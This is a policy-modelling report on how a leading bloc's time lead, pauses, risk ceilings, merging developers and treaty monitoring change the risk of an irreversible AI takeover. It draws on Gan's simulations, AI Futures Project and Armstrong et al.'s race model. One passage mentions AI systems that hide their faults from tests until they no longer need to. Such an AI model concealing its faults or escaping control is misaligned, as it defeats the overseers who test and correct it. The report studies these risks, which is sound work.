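If the bloc's own hazard is currently *h*, then *X* more months of lead remove *h* × (1 − e^(−σ*X*)). The two are equal when

*X* = −(1/σ) × ln(1 − *g*/*h*)

The table gives *X* for an outsider with a 30 percent risk. In the third column, the bloc has no lead and a 40 percent risk. In the last column, it already has a twelve-month lead and a 17 percent risk.

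| Shut-out probability | Hazard the outsider adds | Worth in months, starting with no lead | Worth in months, starting with a 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.357 | 13.9 | No amount of lead is enough |
| 0.5 | 0.163 | 4.5 | 26 |
| 0.9 | 0.030 | 0.7 | 2.1 |

Recruiting one outsider is worth more than a year of lead if the first success gives no protection, but only about three weeks if it stops nine attempts in ten. The bloc should therefore give up a lot of time to recruit a rival state's open programme, which it could hardly stop. It should give up much less for a criminal group that the police can probably catch, unless that group is far more reckless.

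The last column is higher because lead has diminishing returns. With twelve months of lead, the bloc's remaining hazard is only 0.182. With no shut-out, the outsider adds 0.357, so even a perfectly safe bloc couldn't make up for it. Offsetting several outsiders uses up the bloc's removable hazard even faster. With an even chance of shut-out and no initial lead, it takes 4.5 months of lead to offset one outsider and 36 months to offset three.

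Extra months of lead are worth more than recruiting an outsider when the bloc can use them to remove more of its own remaining hazard than the outsider would add after any shut-out. This is most likely when the bloc is still dangerous, safety work is productive and later attempts seldom get through. For example, if the bloc has no lead, six more months are worth more than recruiting one 30 percent outsider when *c* is above 38 percent. If it already has twelve months of lead, *c* has to be above 76 percent.

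### What a year might buy

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) gives one estimate of what a lead could achieve. It proposes ways for the American government to slow its own companies without waiting for China. In its scenario, AI developed at full speed would take a year and a half to go from automating all coding to outperforming top human experts at virtually every mental task, with a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover. Regulation could cut that chance to about 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China.

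The forecasters offer these figures only as examples and say they are highly uncertain about both the speed and the difficulty of alignment. The cumulative hazard falls from 1.39 to 0.51. They think slowing down without China could gain about a year at most. If that extra year accounted for the whole reduction, σ would be about 0.083 a month, close to the value in the illustrations above. This probably overstates the effect of extra time, because their regulation would also make companies use safer designs and withdraw models caught misbehaving.

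They then spread the 40 percent over three companies and get an average allowance of roughly 1 percent per company per month. This works for an eighteen-month takeoff, over which the three companies would accumulate a 42 percent risk. But if the slowdown stretched the takeoff to thirty months, the same allowance would add up to 60 percent. To stay at 40 percent, the companies would each have to average less than 0.6 percent a month. A limit on monthly risk has to get stricter as the takeoff gets longer, or the extra time won't reduce the total risk.

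AI Futures Project puts the American lead in capabilities at four to eight months. But it estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because much of China's progress draws on American models and methods. Scher and colleagues guessed six months. For a bloc that starts at 40 percent, having twelve months instead of six changes the risk by ten percentage points.

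Theft could wipe out the lead. American companies are far from able to keep out a determined state, so China might get a superhuman system right after they do. Suppose a bloc thinks it has twelve months, but there is a 30 percent chance that somebody steals its model and leaves it with none. Its average risk is then 24 percent instead of 17, the same increase as losing more than four months of lead. The forecasters suggest that companies might even end up further ahead if they slowed capabilities work and sped up security work.

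They also think that a month late in the takeoff is worth more than a month early on, because more capable AI systems can do more of the safety research and going too fast is more dangerous by then. In the model, σ therefore rises over time. If a month of work had a yield of 0.03 early on and 0.15 near the end, a bloc starting at 40 percent would get down to 30 percent by spending twelve months early, and to 8 percent by spending them late.

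This affects which rule a government should choose. The simplest option in the proposal is a temporary halt to improving frontier models. Another would make companies use, say, 70 percent of their computing power to serve customers and 25 percent for published safety research. The forecasters concede that fixed shares like these would gain time mostly at fairly low capability levels. A third option would let companies do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. It would slow progress more at high capability levels, where extra time is more valuable.

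Their preferred rule would cap risk itself and place outside assessors inside each company. A company could move quickly while it could show that its systems were safe, and would have to slow down when it couldn't. But the rule depends on people judging risks that nobody has measured before, under pressure from the companies. A government could also use it to punish a company it disliked, which would be harder under a rule based on a fixed share of computing power.

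### Plan C, or burning the lead

Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, one of the same forecasters, describes five courses open to an American president in 80,000 Hours' July 2026 interview, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Under Plan D, the default, companies race as fast as they can. Under Plan C, the United States still races China but "burns the lead", spending it on safeguards that slow it down by no more than a few months. Plan B is the same except that the United States also tries to hold China back, perhaps by sabotage. Plan A is the joint slowdown, and Plan S is a complete shutdown.

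In the terms used here, Plan C uses *L*, Plan B tries to lengthen it by force, and Plan A turns the nearest outsider into a member. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group wants development to take "many, many years, maybe a decade or so", rather than one year.

*distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap*, a summary of the group's rough technical notes, describes how a company should use its lead under Plan C. The notes assume that a responsible company leads by one to twelve months and that its leaders will accept costly delays. The company should improve its AI systems until they are capable enough to take over AI research and safety research from people. It should then pause and have the systems work on making themselves trustworthy before handing the research over to them. The pause uses most of the lead and leaves the rest so that the systems have time to build their successors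 safely.

The notes also list exceptions. A company with an unusually large lead can also pause earlier. If security is so poor that China's progress comes mostly from leaked models, a company that slows down early loses almost none of its lead, because China slows down too. The company could then match China's pace.

An unusual option is to stop completely, let a competitor overtake, put everything into safety research and give the results to whoever is in front. The notes call this self-immolation and describe company leaders as unlikely to accept it. In the earlier example with one outsider whose risk is 60 percent, the best wait gives a total risk of 31 percent, so stopping would be better only if the donated research roughly halved the outsider's risk. The notes express doubt that a competitor would use the research properly, but add that this doubt is convenient for a company that wants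 to stay ahead.

According to the notes, an AI takeover is arguably still the most likely outcome even when a company does all this well. Kokotajlo is just as pessimistic. He told 80,000 Hours that three months is nowhere near enough to solve alignment and that it will probably take more than a year. Developers may have to halt several times and redo training runs with different designs. A system may also hide its faults until it no longer needs to, so quick tests won't find them all.

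If he is right, the exponential formula overstates the benefit of short leads. It makes the first month the most valuable, and a three-month lead lowers the risk from 40 to 33 percent. But if safety work only helps once it is complete, and completing it takes a year, leads of three, six and nine months would all be worthless, and extending a lead from six months to twelve would bring the entire benefit. Lead beyond a year would add nothing. In that case, recruiting the nearest outsider could matter far more than the exchange rates above imply.

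The formula also overstates the benefit of very long leads. With σ at 0.086, ten years would lower a 40 percent risk to about one in 60,000. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15 percent even if the world follows Plan A and takes about a decade. Some of that risk may come from dangers other than misaligned AI, but his estimate suggests that part of the risk doesn't shrink with time, or shrinks much more slowly. The exponential curve is most believable for leads of several months to a few years, the range that Plan C and most recruitment decisions involve.

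### Will the bloc spend its lead?

All of these calculations assume that the bloc uses its lead for safety work. It might instead use the lead to get further ahead or to reach the finish sooner.

Forethought objects that even if merging Western projects gave the United States a larger lead, a government that had promoted the merger as a way to beat China could find it politically harder to pause at the crucial moment.

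Being ahead can also make people feel safe. Kokotajlo guesses that the United States is more likely than China to take loss of control seriously but less likely to want a deal, because the leader will tend to think things are fine and keep going. The notes on Plan C predict that companies will in practice push capabilities past the points where they should stop, so the notes' recommendation is meant for a leader that behaves better than the notes predict any real one will.

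A modeller can include this by letting *f* be the share of the lead that the bloc actually spends on safety:

*h* = *h*₀ × e^(−σ*fL*)

A merged project with a twelve-month lead that spends only a quarter of it has a risk of 33 percent. A looser group with a six-month lead that spends all of it has a risk of 26 percent. So if consolidation doubles the lead but more than halves the share spent, it makes the bloc more dangerous. Spending the lead reliably also lowers risk. A bloc that always spends half of a twelve-month lead has a risk of 26 percent, while one with an even chance of spending all or none of it averages 28 percent.

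The usual answer is to decide in advance when to stop. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends clear risk thresholds beyond which development must halt, and emergency pauses that either the technical staff or the leadership can start. It also recommends that the project keep checking whether it is on course to control systems smarter than people, and remain able to abandon rapid development if it isn't. These rules would make continuing to race more conspicuous but not impossible, since a government that can set a threshold can usually waive it, and would be most tempted to do so when a rival seemed close.

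AI Futures Project presents the ability to change course as an advantage of a slowdown, because the United States could speed up again if China were about to overtake it. A slowdown is easier to argue for when it doesn't commit the country to losing. But the most dangerous part of development might then happen during the sprint. The United States would have used up its months of caution at lower capability levels, where they help least, and would have none left for the end.

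A collapsed agreement could have the same effect on a larger scale. Kokotajlo gives the example of countries that are a year away from superintelligence in 2029 and agree to slow down. If the deal breaks down in 2033, they will have many more chips and may be only a month away. Safety research done during those four years would still help, but developers would have almost no time to study the new systems as they appeared. Plan A would let each side destroy the data centres the other has built since the deal began, so that a renewed race would start from roughly where the old one stopped.

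## A simulation in which an outsider catches up with the leader

In the waiting formula, each outsider's arrival rate stays the same whatever the bloc does. Real outsiders copy the leader's methods and train on its models' outputs, so they have less to copy when the leader slows down. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, includes this effect in *Agreements Have a Clock*, his simulation of a leading country and a follower six months behind it. In this report's terms, the leader is the bloc and the follower is a single outsider.

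### How danger builds up in one country

The simulation covers a takeoff that lasts 18 months at full speed, as in AI Futures Project's example. Capability, *F*, runs from 0, when AI fully automates coding, to 1, when it outperforms top human experts in every domain.

Each country divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. The leader's usual shares are 45, 50 and 5 percent. Its total computing power, *K*, doubles every six months whatever the policy. If a share *x* goes to capability research, then

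d*F*/d*t* = φ(*F*) × √(*xK*)

Because of the square root, four times the computing power only doubles the pace. The productivity of research, φ(*F*), rises tenfold over the takeoff because better AI systems do better research. Progress therefore accelerates, with the leader needing about 15 months for the first half of the index and three months for the second.

Safety research builds a stock of knowledge, *S*, which protects every later system:

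d*S*/d*t* = σ × *y*

Here σ is the safety yield, 0.086 a month, and *y* depends on the share of computing power that goes to safety. The value of *y* is 0.5 when that share is zero, 1 at the usual 5 percent, about 1.6 at 25 percent and about 2.2 at 55 percent.

The hazard in any month is then

hazard = [state(*F*) + step(*F*) × d*F*/d*t*] × e^(−*S*)

State hazard is the danger of having a system. It builds up every month the system runs, because the system could go wrong at any time. Step hazard is the danger of advancing to a stronger system whose properties are still unknown. Gan (2026) explains in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that step hazard depends on how far capability moves, not on how fast. A slower takeoff therefore adds months of state hazard and leaves step hazard unchanged, unless the country learns something useful in the extra time.

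In the simulation it usually does. A year of ordinary safety work multiplies all later hazard by 0.36. If the country stops capability research for that year and moves the computing power into safety, the multiplier is about 0.11.

At full speed the leader's hazard adds up to 1.39, which corresponds to the 75 percent risk in AI Futures Project's example. State hazard and step hazard each contribute half. Three quarters of the total falls in the second half of the capability index, so at full speed the leader faces most of the danger in the last three months.

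### Why a six-month lag gives a halted leader twelve months

Each month, the follower's own research moves it forward by *a*, and diffusion (everything it learns from the leader) closes a fraction δ of the gap. When the gap is *G*, the follower's speed is *a* + δ*G* per month.

If the leader halts, the gap shrinks at exactly that speed:

d*G*/d*t* = −*a* − δ*G*

Starting from a gap of *G*₀, the solution is

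*G*(*t*) = (*G*₀ + *a*/δ) × e^(−δ*t*) − *a*/δ

The follower has caught up when *G* reaches zero. Solving for that moment gives the catch-up time:

*T** = ln(1 + *u*)/δ, where *u* = δ*G*₀/*a*

The ratio *u* compares diffusion with own research at the moment of the halt. (This version treats the follower's own research as constant. The full simulation lets it accelerate.)

Suppose a follower is six months behind the leader and keeping pace with it. If one unit is a month of the leader's progress, the follower advances by one unit a month. Suppose 0.2 of that comes from its own research and 0.8 from diffusion. Then δ is 0.8/6, or 0.133, and *u* is 4, so the catch-up time is ln 5/0.133, or 12 months. The gap falls from 6 units to 1.9 in the first six months. Closing the last 1.9 units takes another six months, because little is left to copy and the follower relies mostly on its own slow research.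 If all its progress had been its own, it would have caught up in six months.

The 12-month catch-up time is an input to the simulation. Gan took it and the length of the lead from AI Futures Project's estimates, then calculated how much diffusion would make the two figures consistent. In the accelerating version, diffusion has to account for 81 percent of the follower's initial progress. This share is sensitive to the length of the lead. Under the simple formula, with the catch-up time fixed at 12 months, it is 94 percent for a four-month lead and 58 percent for an eight-month lead. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, and a lead of that length would make the share about 70 percent.

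Nobody has measured this share directly. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, argue that the important question for anyone considering a slowdown is what the gap would become if the United States slowed down. They split Chinese capabilities into homegrown and US-derived ones, which is close to the split between own research and diffusion. They count smuggled chips as US-derived, but in the simulation these would belong under own research, because they would speed up the follower's own research and that effect doesn't fade when the leader halts.

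A leader can also slow down without halting, and the follower will never overtake it if it still advances at least as fast as the follower's own research. In the calibrated simulation, 0.86 percent of the leader's computing power is enough, because the follower's own research is so weak. At 0.5 percent, with a quarter of computing power spent on safety, the follower overtakes after about 20 months.

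But a leader can stay ahead and still have less time to react. In the illustration above, a leader that slowed to half speed would never lose its lead, yet its catch-up time would fall from 12 months towards seven.

### What each policy does to total risk

The main version of the simulation assumes that the danger ends when either country completes the takeoff. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, gives an example of how that could happen: an AI that outperforms top experts and is still under control might help to align its successors. The next table shows the total risk under this rule, which country causes the catastrophe, and the total risk if both countries instead carry on to the end. (Rounding explains why some parts don't add up exactly.)

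| Leader's policy | Total risk | Caused by leader | Caused by follower | Total if both finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-speed race | 80% | 67% | 13% | 99% |
| 12-month pause, research computing moved to safety | 29% | 19% | 10% | 94% |
| 12-month pause, all computing to customers | 71% | 53% | 18% | 96% |
| 5% on capability research, 25% on safety | 41% | 11% | 31% | 86% |
| 0.85% on capability research, 25% on safety | 67% | 4% | 64% | 67% |
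| Full-speed research, 25% on safety | 57% | 41% | 16% | 99% |
| Research only with older models | 87% | 51% | 36% | 97% |
| Monthly risk ceiling | 97% | 49% | 47% | 99% |

In the race, the leader finishes while the follower is still some way below the most dangerous levels, so the leader causes most of the catastrophes.

A 12-month pause spent on safety lowers the total from 80 to 29 percent. This is the longest pause the leader can take, because the follower catches up just as it ends. The leader then pulls ahead again, since its computing power quadrupled during the pause and its takeoff needs only about 11 months instead of 18. A pause of the same length in which the leader gives all its computing power to customers achieves very little, because safety knowledge grows at only half the usual rate and the follower overtakes the leader.

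If the leader spends 5 percent on capability research and 25 percent on safety, the takeoff lasts about 33 months by the model's equations. The leader becomes much safer, and its own systems cause only 11 percent of the risk. But the follower narrows the gap in that time while learning about safety at half the leader's ordinary rate, and it causes 31 percent. If the leader spends only 0.85 percent on capability research, the takeoff lasts 47 months and nearly all the risk comes from the follower.

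A leader that can't accept any delay can still reduce total catastrophe risk to 57 percent by keeping its research at full speed and shifting a quarter of its computing power from serving customers to safety.

### What it means for a country to cause part of the risk

To attribute risk to a country, the simulation takes that country's hazard at each moment and multiplies it by the chance that neither country has caused a catastrophe yet. Adding this up over the whole period gives the probability that the first catastrophe comes from that country:

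risk from follower = ∫ (follower's hazard) × e^(−*H*) d*t*

where *H* is the cumulative hazard from both countries up to that moment. The two countries' shares add up to the total risk, which their separate probabilities would not.

A government that removed the follower from this race would reduce total risk by less than the follower's 13 percent share of outcomes. If the follower had never existed, total risk would fall by only five points, from 80 to 75 percent, because the leader would go on to fail in many of the cases where the follower had failed first. The follower's own risk, however, is higher than its share. The leader's 75 percent risk corresponds to a hazard of 1.39, and the total risk of 80 percent corresponds to a hazard of 1.61, so the follower adds a hazard of 0.22, which on its own would be a 20 percent risk. The follower causes only 13 percent of outcomes because the leader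 fails first in some of the cases where both would have failed.

The comparison reverses at the risk ceiling, where the follower causes 47 percent of outcomes but removing it would lower total risk by only 32 points, from 97 to 65 percent.

### Why a ceiling that makes the leader safer raises the total

A monthly risk ceiling makes the leader slow down just enough to keep its hazard below a limit, and moves the freed computing power into safety. The ceiling lowers the leader's risk from 75 to 65 percent when there is no follower, but raises total risk from 80 to 97 percent when there is one.

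The ceiling has little effect early in the takeoff, when the hazard is low. It slows the leader near the end, so the leader spends its extra months just below the final milestone. Meanwhile, diffusion helps the follower close the gap until the catch-up time is a month and a half. Two countries then have highly capable systems, and the follower has far less safety knowledge. When the totals are again converted into hazards, the follower's separate risk before the first arrival rises from about 20 percent in the race to about 91 percent with the ceiling. Allowing researchers to use only older models has the same drawback on a smaller scale.

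The simulation is therefore a reason to be cautious about AI Futures Project's preferred rule, a cap on risk, when the cap constrains only one side. The project's forecasters partly allow for this, as they would relax the cap if China accelerated.

But the 97 percent doesn't apply directly to the example of a cap at 1 percent per company per month. The follower could finish through its own research in about four years, so a leader that stays ahead must finish sooner. At 1 percent a month, the leader could accumulate a risk of at most 38 percent in that time, not 65 percent. The simulation must therefore use a much looser cap.

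The harm from the ceiling also depends on assuming that the danger ends when the first country finishes. That assumption favors racing, because a racing leader finishes before the follower becomes dangerous. If both countries carry on to the end, the race and the ceiling both give a 99 percent risk of catastrophe.

### If the follower carries on after the leader finishes

When both takeoffs run to completion, the leader's 12-month pause lowers total risk only from 99 to 94 percent. The follower's takeoff carries a risk of well over 90 percent, because the follower learns about safety at half the leader's rate and gets through the most dangerous levels more slowly. Total risk can't fall below that level however careful the leader is, as was also true in the simpler formulas when an outsider had a high *r*.

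Better safety work by the follower can reduce the risk after a pause. If the follower learns at the leader's ordinary rate, the risk falls from 94 to 62 percent. If it keeps its own slower programme and adds half of the leader's safety progress, the risk falls to 47 percent. The second option does better because the leader learns about 2.2 times as fast as usual during the pause, and half of that plus the follower's own work comes to nearly 1.6 times the leader's ordinary rate. Sharing safety research helps much less in a full-speed race. The leader never learns faster than usual in that case, so the two options are identical and both leave the risk at 94 percent.

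The two rules about when the danger ends correspond to a shut-out probability, *c*, of 1 and 0. Values in between are easy to add if a single event settles the matter when the first country finishes:

risk after the pause = *c* × 29% + (1 − *c*) × 94%

If the chance of shutting the follower out, *c*, is 50 percent, the risk of catastrophe is about 62 percent. The world is more likely than not to survive only if *c* exceeds 68 percent.

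The best policy also depends on *c*. At *c* = 1, the pause is best by a wide margin. The very slow takeoff, with 0.85 percent of computing power on capability research, has a 67 percent risk under either rule, because the two countries reach the end together and the follower has nothing left to do. The pause has a lower risk than this only if *c* is above about 42 percent.

### How much of the benefit the follower erodes

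In this simulation, full consolidation would mean that the follower joins the pause. If both countries pause for 12 months and continue their safety work, total risk is 27 percent, compared with 29 percent when the leader pauses alone. The follower's absence therefore makes little difference for a pause of that length, provided the first arrival ends the danger.

The follower's absence matters more because it limits how long the leader can wait. The leader can't pause alone for more than 12 months without being overtaken, but a joint pause could last longer. The leader's own pause lowers the risk from 80 to 29 percent, while two years of joint restraint would lower it to 7 percent. The follower therefore removes 30 percent of the benefit of joint restraint.

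If the danger continues after the first arrival, the follower erodes 75 percent of the benefit of a joint two-year pause. The joint pause lowers the risk from 99 to 79 percent, while a pause by the leader alone lowers it only to 94 percent. The share lost is larger than when the danger ends with the first arrival, but the joint pause's benefit is much smaller.

Policy could also try to slow the follower. Halving the rate of diffusion, for instance by guarding models better against theft and distillation, lengthens the catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months and the leader's longest pause to 15.2 months. Total risk falls from 29 to 18 percent. Only 4.4 percentage points of that reduction come directly from the slower follower, and the rest comes from using the longer pause. Cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter, a rough stand-in for restrictions on chips, lengthens the catch-up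 time to 13.5 months and lowers total risk to 24 percent. The simulation doesn't cover what either measure would cost or how a government would achieve it.

With a six-month lead and a twelve-month catch-up time, cutting either diffusion or the outsider's own research by 10 percent adds about 0.6 months to the catch-up time. For small changes like these, own research matters more when the lead is a larger share of the catch-up time.

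### Why a joint pause becomes harder to keep

During a joint pause neither country's capability changes, so the gap stays the same, but the time the follower would need to catch up falls. Chips keep accumulating, and a follower that secretly restarts its programme after two years has far more of them than it had when the pause began.

In the simple illustration, the follower's own research doubles each year. After one year, *u* falls from 4 to 2 and the catch-up time falls from 12 months to 8.2. After two years, *u* is 1 and the catch-up time is 5.2 months. The full simulation gives catch-up times of 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two. An inspection system that takes up to ten months to detect cheating is therefore fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later.

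*Agreements Have a Clock* works out what this does to a treaty by treating it as a game. Each country gets 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both race, 3.2 if it advances secretly and the other doesn't respond in time, and 0.6 if it waits while the other gets ahead. Monitoring produces *m* findings a month on average when someone cheats, and the other side has *w* months to respond. A cheat therefore escapes with probability e^(−*mw*) and otherwise ends up in a race. Complying is at least as good as cheating when

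e^(−*mw*) × 3.2 + (1 − e^(−*mw*)) × 1.0 ≤ 2.5

This requires *mw* to be at least ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. With a 12-month window, monitoring that catches a cheat only 32 percent of the time is enough to make cheating unprofitable, because a country loses so much if it is caught. But this does not guarantee safety, since a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time.

Monitoring also costs money, and at a price of 27 per unit of *m*, neither country will pay for more than 1.5/27, or 0.056, findings a month, because beyond that it would rather race. The window must then be at least 6.9 months, and the follower's window falls below that at month 18.9 of the pause. The agreement can last until month 31.8 if monitoring costs half as much, but the countries never agree if it costs twice as much. An agreement that also commits the follower to match the leader's safety research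 lasts until month 25.5, because a safer pause is worth more to both sides.

The agreement stops holding sooner if computing power grows faster. If computing power doubles every three months instead of six, the agreement holds only until month 10.9. By the same logic, a treaty that stopped both sides from adding chips would keep the window from shrinking.

A rival with better chips of its own leaves less time from the start. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader but lagged by six months, it would catch up in 4.4 months, and at the basic monitoring cost no agreement would hold even on the first day.

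These dates aren't yet reliable enough to use in drafting a treaty. The values the game assigns to survival and control aren't based on evidence, and changing them changes the results a lot. If the game used the simulation's higher catastrophe risks, an agreement would work only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race is so dangerous that the leader would rather let a cheat go ahead than restart, so its threat to restart isn't credible.

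The game also assumes that being overtaken during the pause is a serious defeat. But in the simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day still finishes second, even if the leader pauses for the full three years, because once the follower is in front it has nobody to copy and its own research is slow. The assumption makes sense only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, such as for military use.

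### How far to trust the numbers

The 18 months, the 75 percent risk, the lead and the catch-up time are the most influential inputs, and all are AI Futures Project's judgments. Gan then chose σ so that a 12-month pause would lower the leader's risk to 40 percent. The group had given that figure for a whole regulatory regime, not for a pause. If a full-speed takeoff carried a 25 percent risk for the leader instead of 75 percent, the race between the two countries would end in catastrophe 28 percent of the time instead of 80 percent.

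The risk also depends on the length of the takeoff. If the takeoff took 36 months at full speed, the leader's best pause would leave a 49 percent risk instead of 29 percent.

Everything the pause achieves depends on σ, which nobody has measured. In the companion paper, Gan asks whether a government could promise both a risk ceiling close to 1 percent a month and a delay of no more than a year. It could keep both promises only if safety research were at least 57 percent as productive as the fitted value, and even that might not be enough.

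Another weakness of the simulation is that the follower keeps to a fixed programme whatever the leader does. A real government might slow down when it saw the leader do so, or might see a chance to win and spend more. The first response, which AI Futures Project hopes for, would make a leader's pause look much better, and the second would make it look much worse.

### Adding more followers

The simulation has only one follower, but its hazards extend to any number. If the countries fail independently, then

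total risk = 1 − e^(−(*H*_leader + *H*₁ + *H*₂ + … + *H*_*m*))

where each term is one country's cumulative hazard up to the moment when the danger ends.

As an illustration based on the published results, suppose the simulation had three identical followers instead of one. In the race, each would add a hazard of 0.22, and total risk would rise from 80 to 87 percent. With the 12-month pause, the leader's hazard is roughly 0.23 and each follower's is about 0.12, so total risk would rise from 29 to about 44 percent. The pause would still reduce total risk by 43 percentage points, compared with 51 when there is one follower.

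If the danger continues after the first arrival, each follower's risk counts in full. Even if all three added half of the leader's safety progress to their own, the risk after a pause would be about 77 percent, compared with 47 percent for one.

Several followers could also learn from each other, which the sum leaves out. A leader deciding how long to pause would have to find out which follower could catch up first, and it may not be the closest one. A follower eight months behind that relies entirely on its own research would catch up with a halted leader in about eight months. A follower only six months behind that gets most of its progress by copying would take about twelve.

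## How competition changes the care developers take

In the two-country simulation, the follower keeps to one programme whatever the leader does, and the simpler formulas give each developer a fixed risk. Real developers choose how much care to take, and a close rival gives them a reason to take less. Consolidation can therefore change *q* and *r* as well as the number of attempts.

### A race in which safety costs speed

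*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this choice. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum *M*, and each team chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins and runs its system, which works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Nobody else makes an attempt, so the shut-out probability described earlier is 1.

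A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *E*, where *E* is its enmity. At an enmity of 0 it doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by *d*. To overtake, the laggard has to set its safety more than *d* below the leader's. If the leader's safety is *s*, the laggard can win with a safety of just under *s* − *d*, which is also what winning is worth to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *E*) × *s*. Overtaking therefore pays if

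*s* − *d* > (1 − *E*) × *s*, or *s* > *d*/*E*

The leader chooses the highest safety that doesn't tempt the laggard, which is *d*/*E*, or full safety if the lead is larger than the enmity. The total risk is then

risk = 1 − *d*/*E*

A lead of 1 equals the speed a team would gain by dropping all its precautions. The numerical examples in this section are illustrations unless a source is named. At full enmity, a lead of 0.3 leaves a 70 percent risk and a lead of 0.6 leaves 40 percent. If the enmity is 0.5, a lead of 0.3 reduces the risk to 40 percent and a lead of 0.5 removes it.

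In this model, a bloc uses its whole lead to increase safety. As in the waiting model with known lags, only the nearest outsider limits the bloc, so recruiting a team in third place changes nothing.

### More teams, more enmity, more knowledge

Extra teams still raise the average risk because they make it more likely that another team is close behind the leader. With *n* teams, the average gap between the best two is *M*/(*n* + 1).

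Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know less. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, they all choose the same level of safety. Cutting safety by a small amount raises a team's chance of winning by 1/*M* per unit cut, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *E*. But the cut also adds danger in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway. The two effects balance at *s* = *M*/(*En*). If each team knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses *s* = *x*/(*En* − *E* + 1), so less capable teams take more risk.

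The table applies their formulas to a maximum capability of 2.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

When every team knows every team's capabilities and enmity is at its maximum, going from five teams to two lowers the risk about as much as halving the enmity does. A real merger might reduce the risk by more than the table shows, because a merged bloc would probably be more capable than a team drawn at random.

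An extra team can make the race safer if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than corner-cutting, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that cut corners. With *M* at 4 and an enmity of 0.5, the risk is 4.7 percent with two teams, 3.1 percent with three and 4.0 percent with five. These races are already fairly safe, so the exception is a poor argument for leaving developers outside a regime.

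The table also suggests that teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capabilities, including their own, and that knowing everyone's is usually more dangerous than knowing only their own. But it is based on the assumption that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to a race between two states. Their "decisiveness" parameter sets how much a better score improves the chance of winning. A state that is half a point ahead wins 62 percent of the time at a decisiveness of 1, and 95 percent at 6. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners is more likely to win the race.

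They found that knowing a rival's capability can raise or lower risk. For example, consider a bloc with a capability of 1.5 that faces one outsider in a fully decisive race, with full enmity and *M* at 2. If the bloc knows only its own capability, it accepts a 25 percent risk. If it learns that the outsider is at 0.3, it can take full precautions, but if it learns that the outsider is at 1.3, it accepts an 80 percent risk. On average, knowing the rival's capability raises risk only when the race is highly decisive. An earlier draft, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager 2022), put the crossover at a decisiveness of about 6 in a simulation. At every level of decisiveness, knowing no one's capability, including one's own, was at least as safe as knowing only one's own or knowing the rival's too. So a bloc would usually do well to let outsiders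 see a clear lead, but perhaps not a narrow one.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also let the loser's safety affect the outcome, which makes the race more dangerous. A bloc faces this situation when its first success only partly protects against later attempts. Some of the harm from each side's carelessness then comes after its rival has won, and each side cares less about that harm. By a formula in Emery and colleagues' draft, two states that don't know their capabilities and have an enmity of 0.9 would choose 45 percent less safety if the loser's precautions counted as much as the winner's. A risk that would otherwise be 20 percent would rise to 56 percent. A low shut-out probability therefore increases the risk both by letting more attempts through and by making everyone less careful with them.

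### Companies that compete for a prize

Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models the same takeoff as the two-country simulation, but with competing companies. Each company chooses what share of its computing power to use for capability research, while the share for safety is fixed at 5 percent. A company that arrives a year ahead of a rival has 2.5 times that rival's chance of winning a commercial prize. If any company causes a catastrophe, they all lose what they stood to gain.

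The companies delay longer when one rule sets the pace for all of them than when each decides alone. Under a common rule, no company gains or loses a place in the race, so the only loss from a month of delay is a month's wait for the profits. Gan sets that loss at 0.25 percent, so the rule extends the takeoff until another month would lower the cumulative hazard by less than 0.0025. A company that slows down alone also loses some of its chance of winning the race, and it counts only its own share of the benefit, although its delay makes all three companies safer. It therefore accepts another month of delay only if that month would lower the hazard by at least 0.083, a threshold 33 times as high.

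| Who sets the pace | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four or five racing companies | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three racing companies | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two racing companies | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three companies, no prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule for all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

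Gan keeps the industry's total hazard at any given pace the same however many companies there are, so risk differs between two companies and five only because their incentives differ. The row for two companies shows roughly what would happen if two of the three companies merged and the third stayed outside. Total risk would fall from 75 to 53 percent, compared with 6 percent if one rule bound all three. The outsider would therefore eliminate 68 percent of the benefit. This estimate treats the merged company as no bigger than the outsider, so a merger that gained a large lead would probably do better.

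Most of the benefit of a common rule also depends on a very long delay. If the rule may delay arrival by at most twelve months, the risk is still 47 percent.

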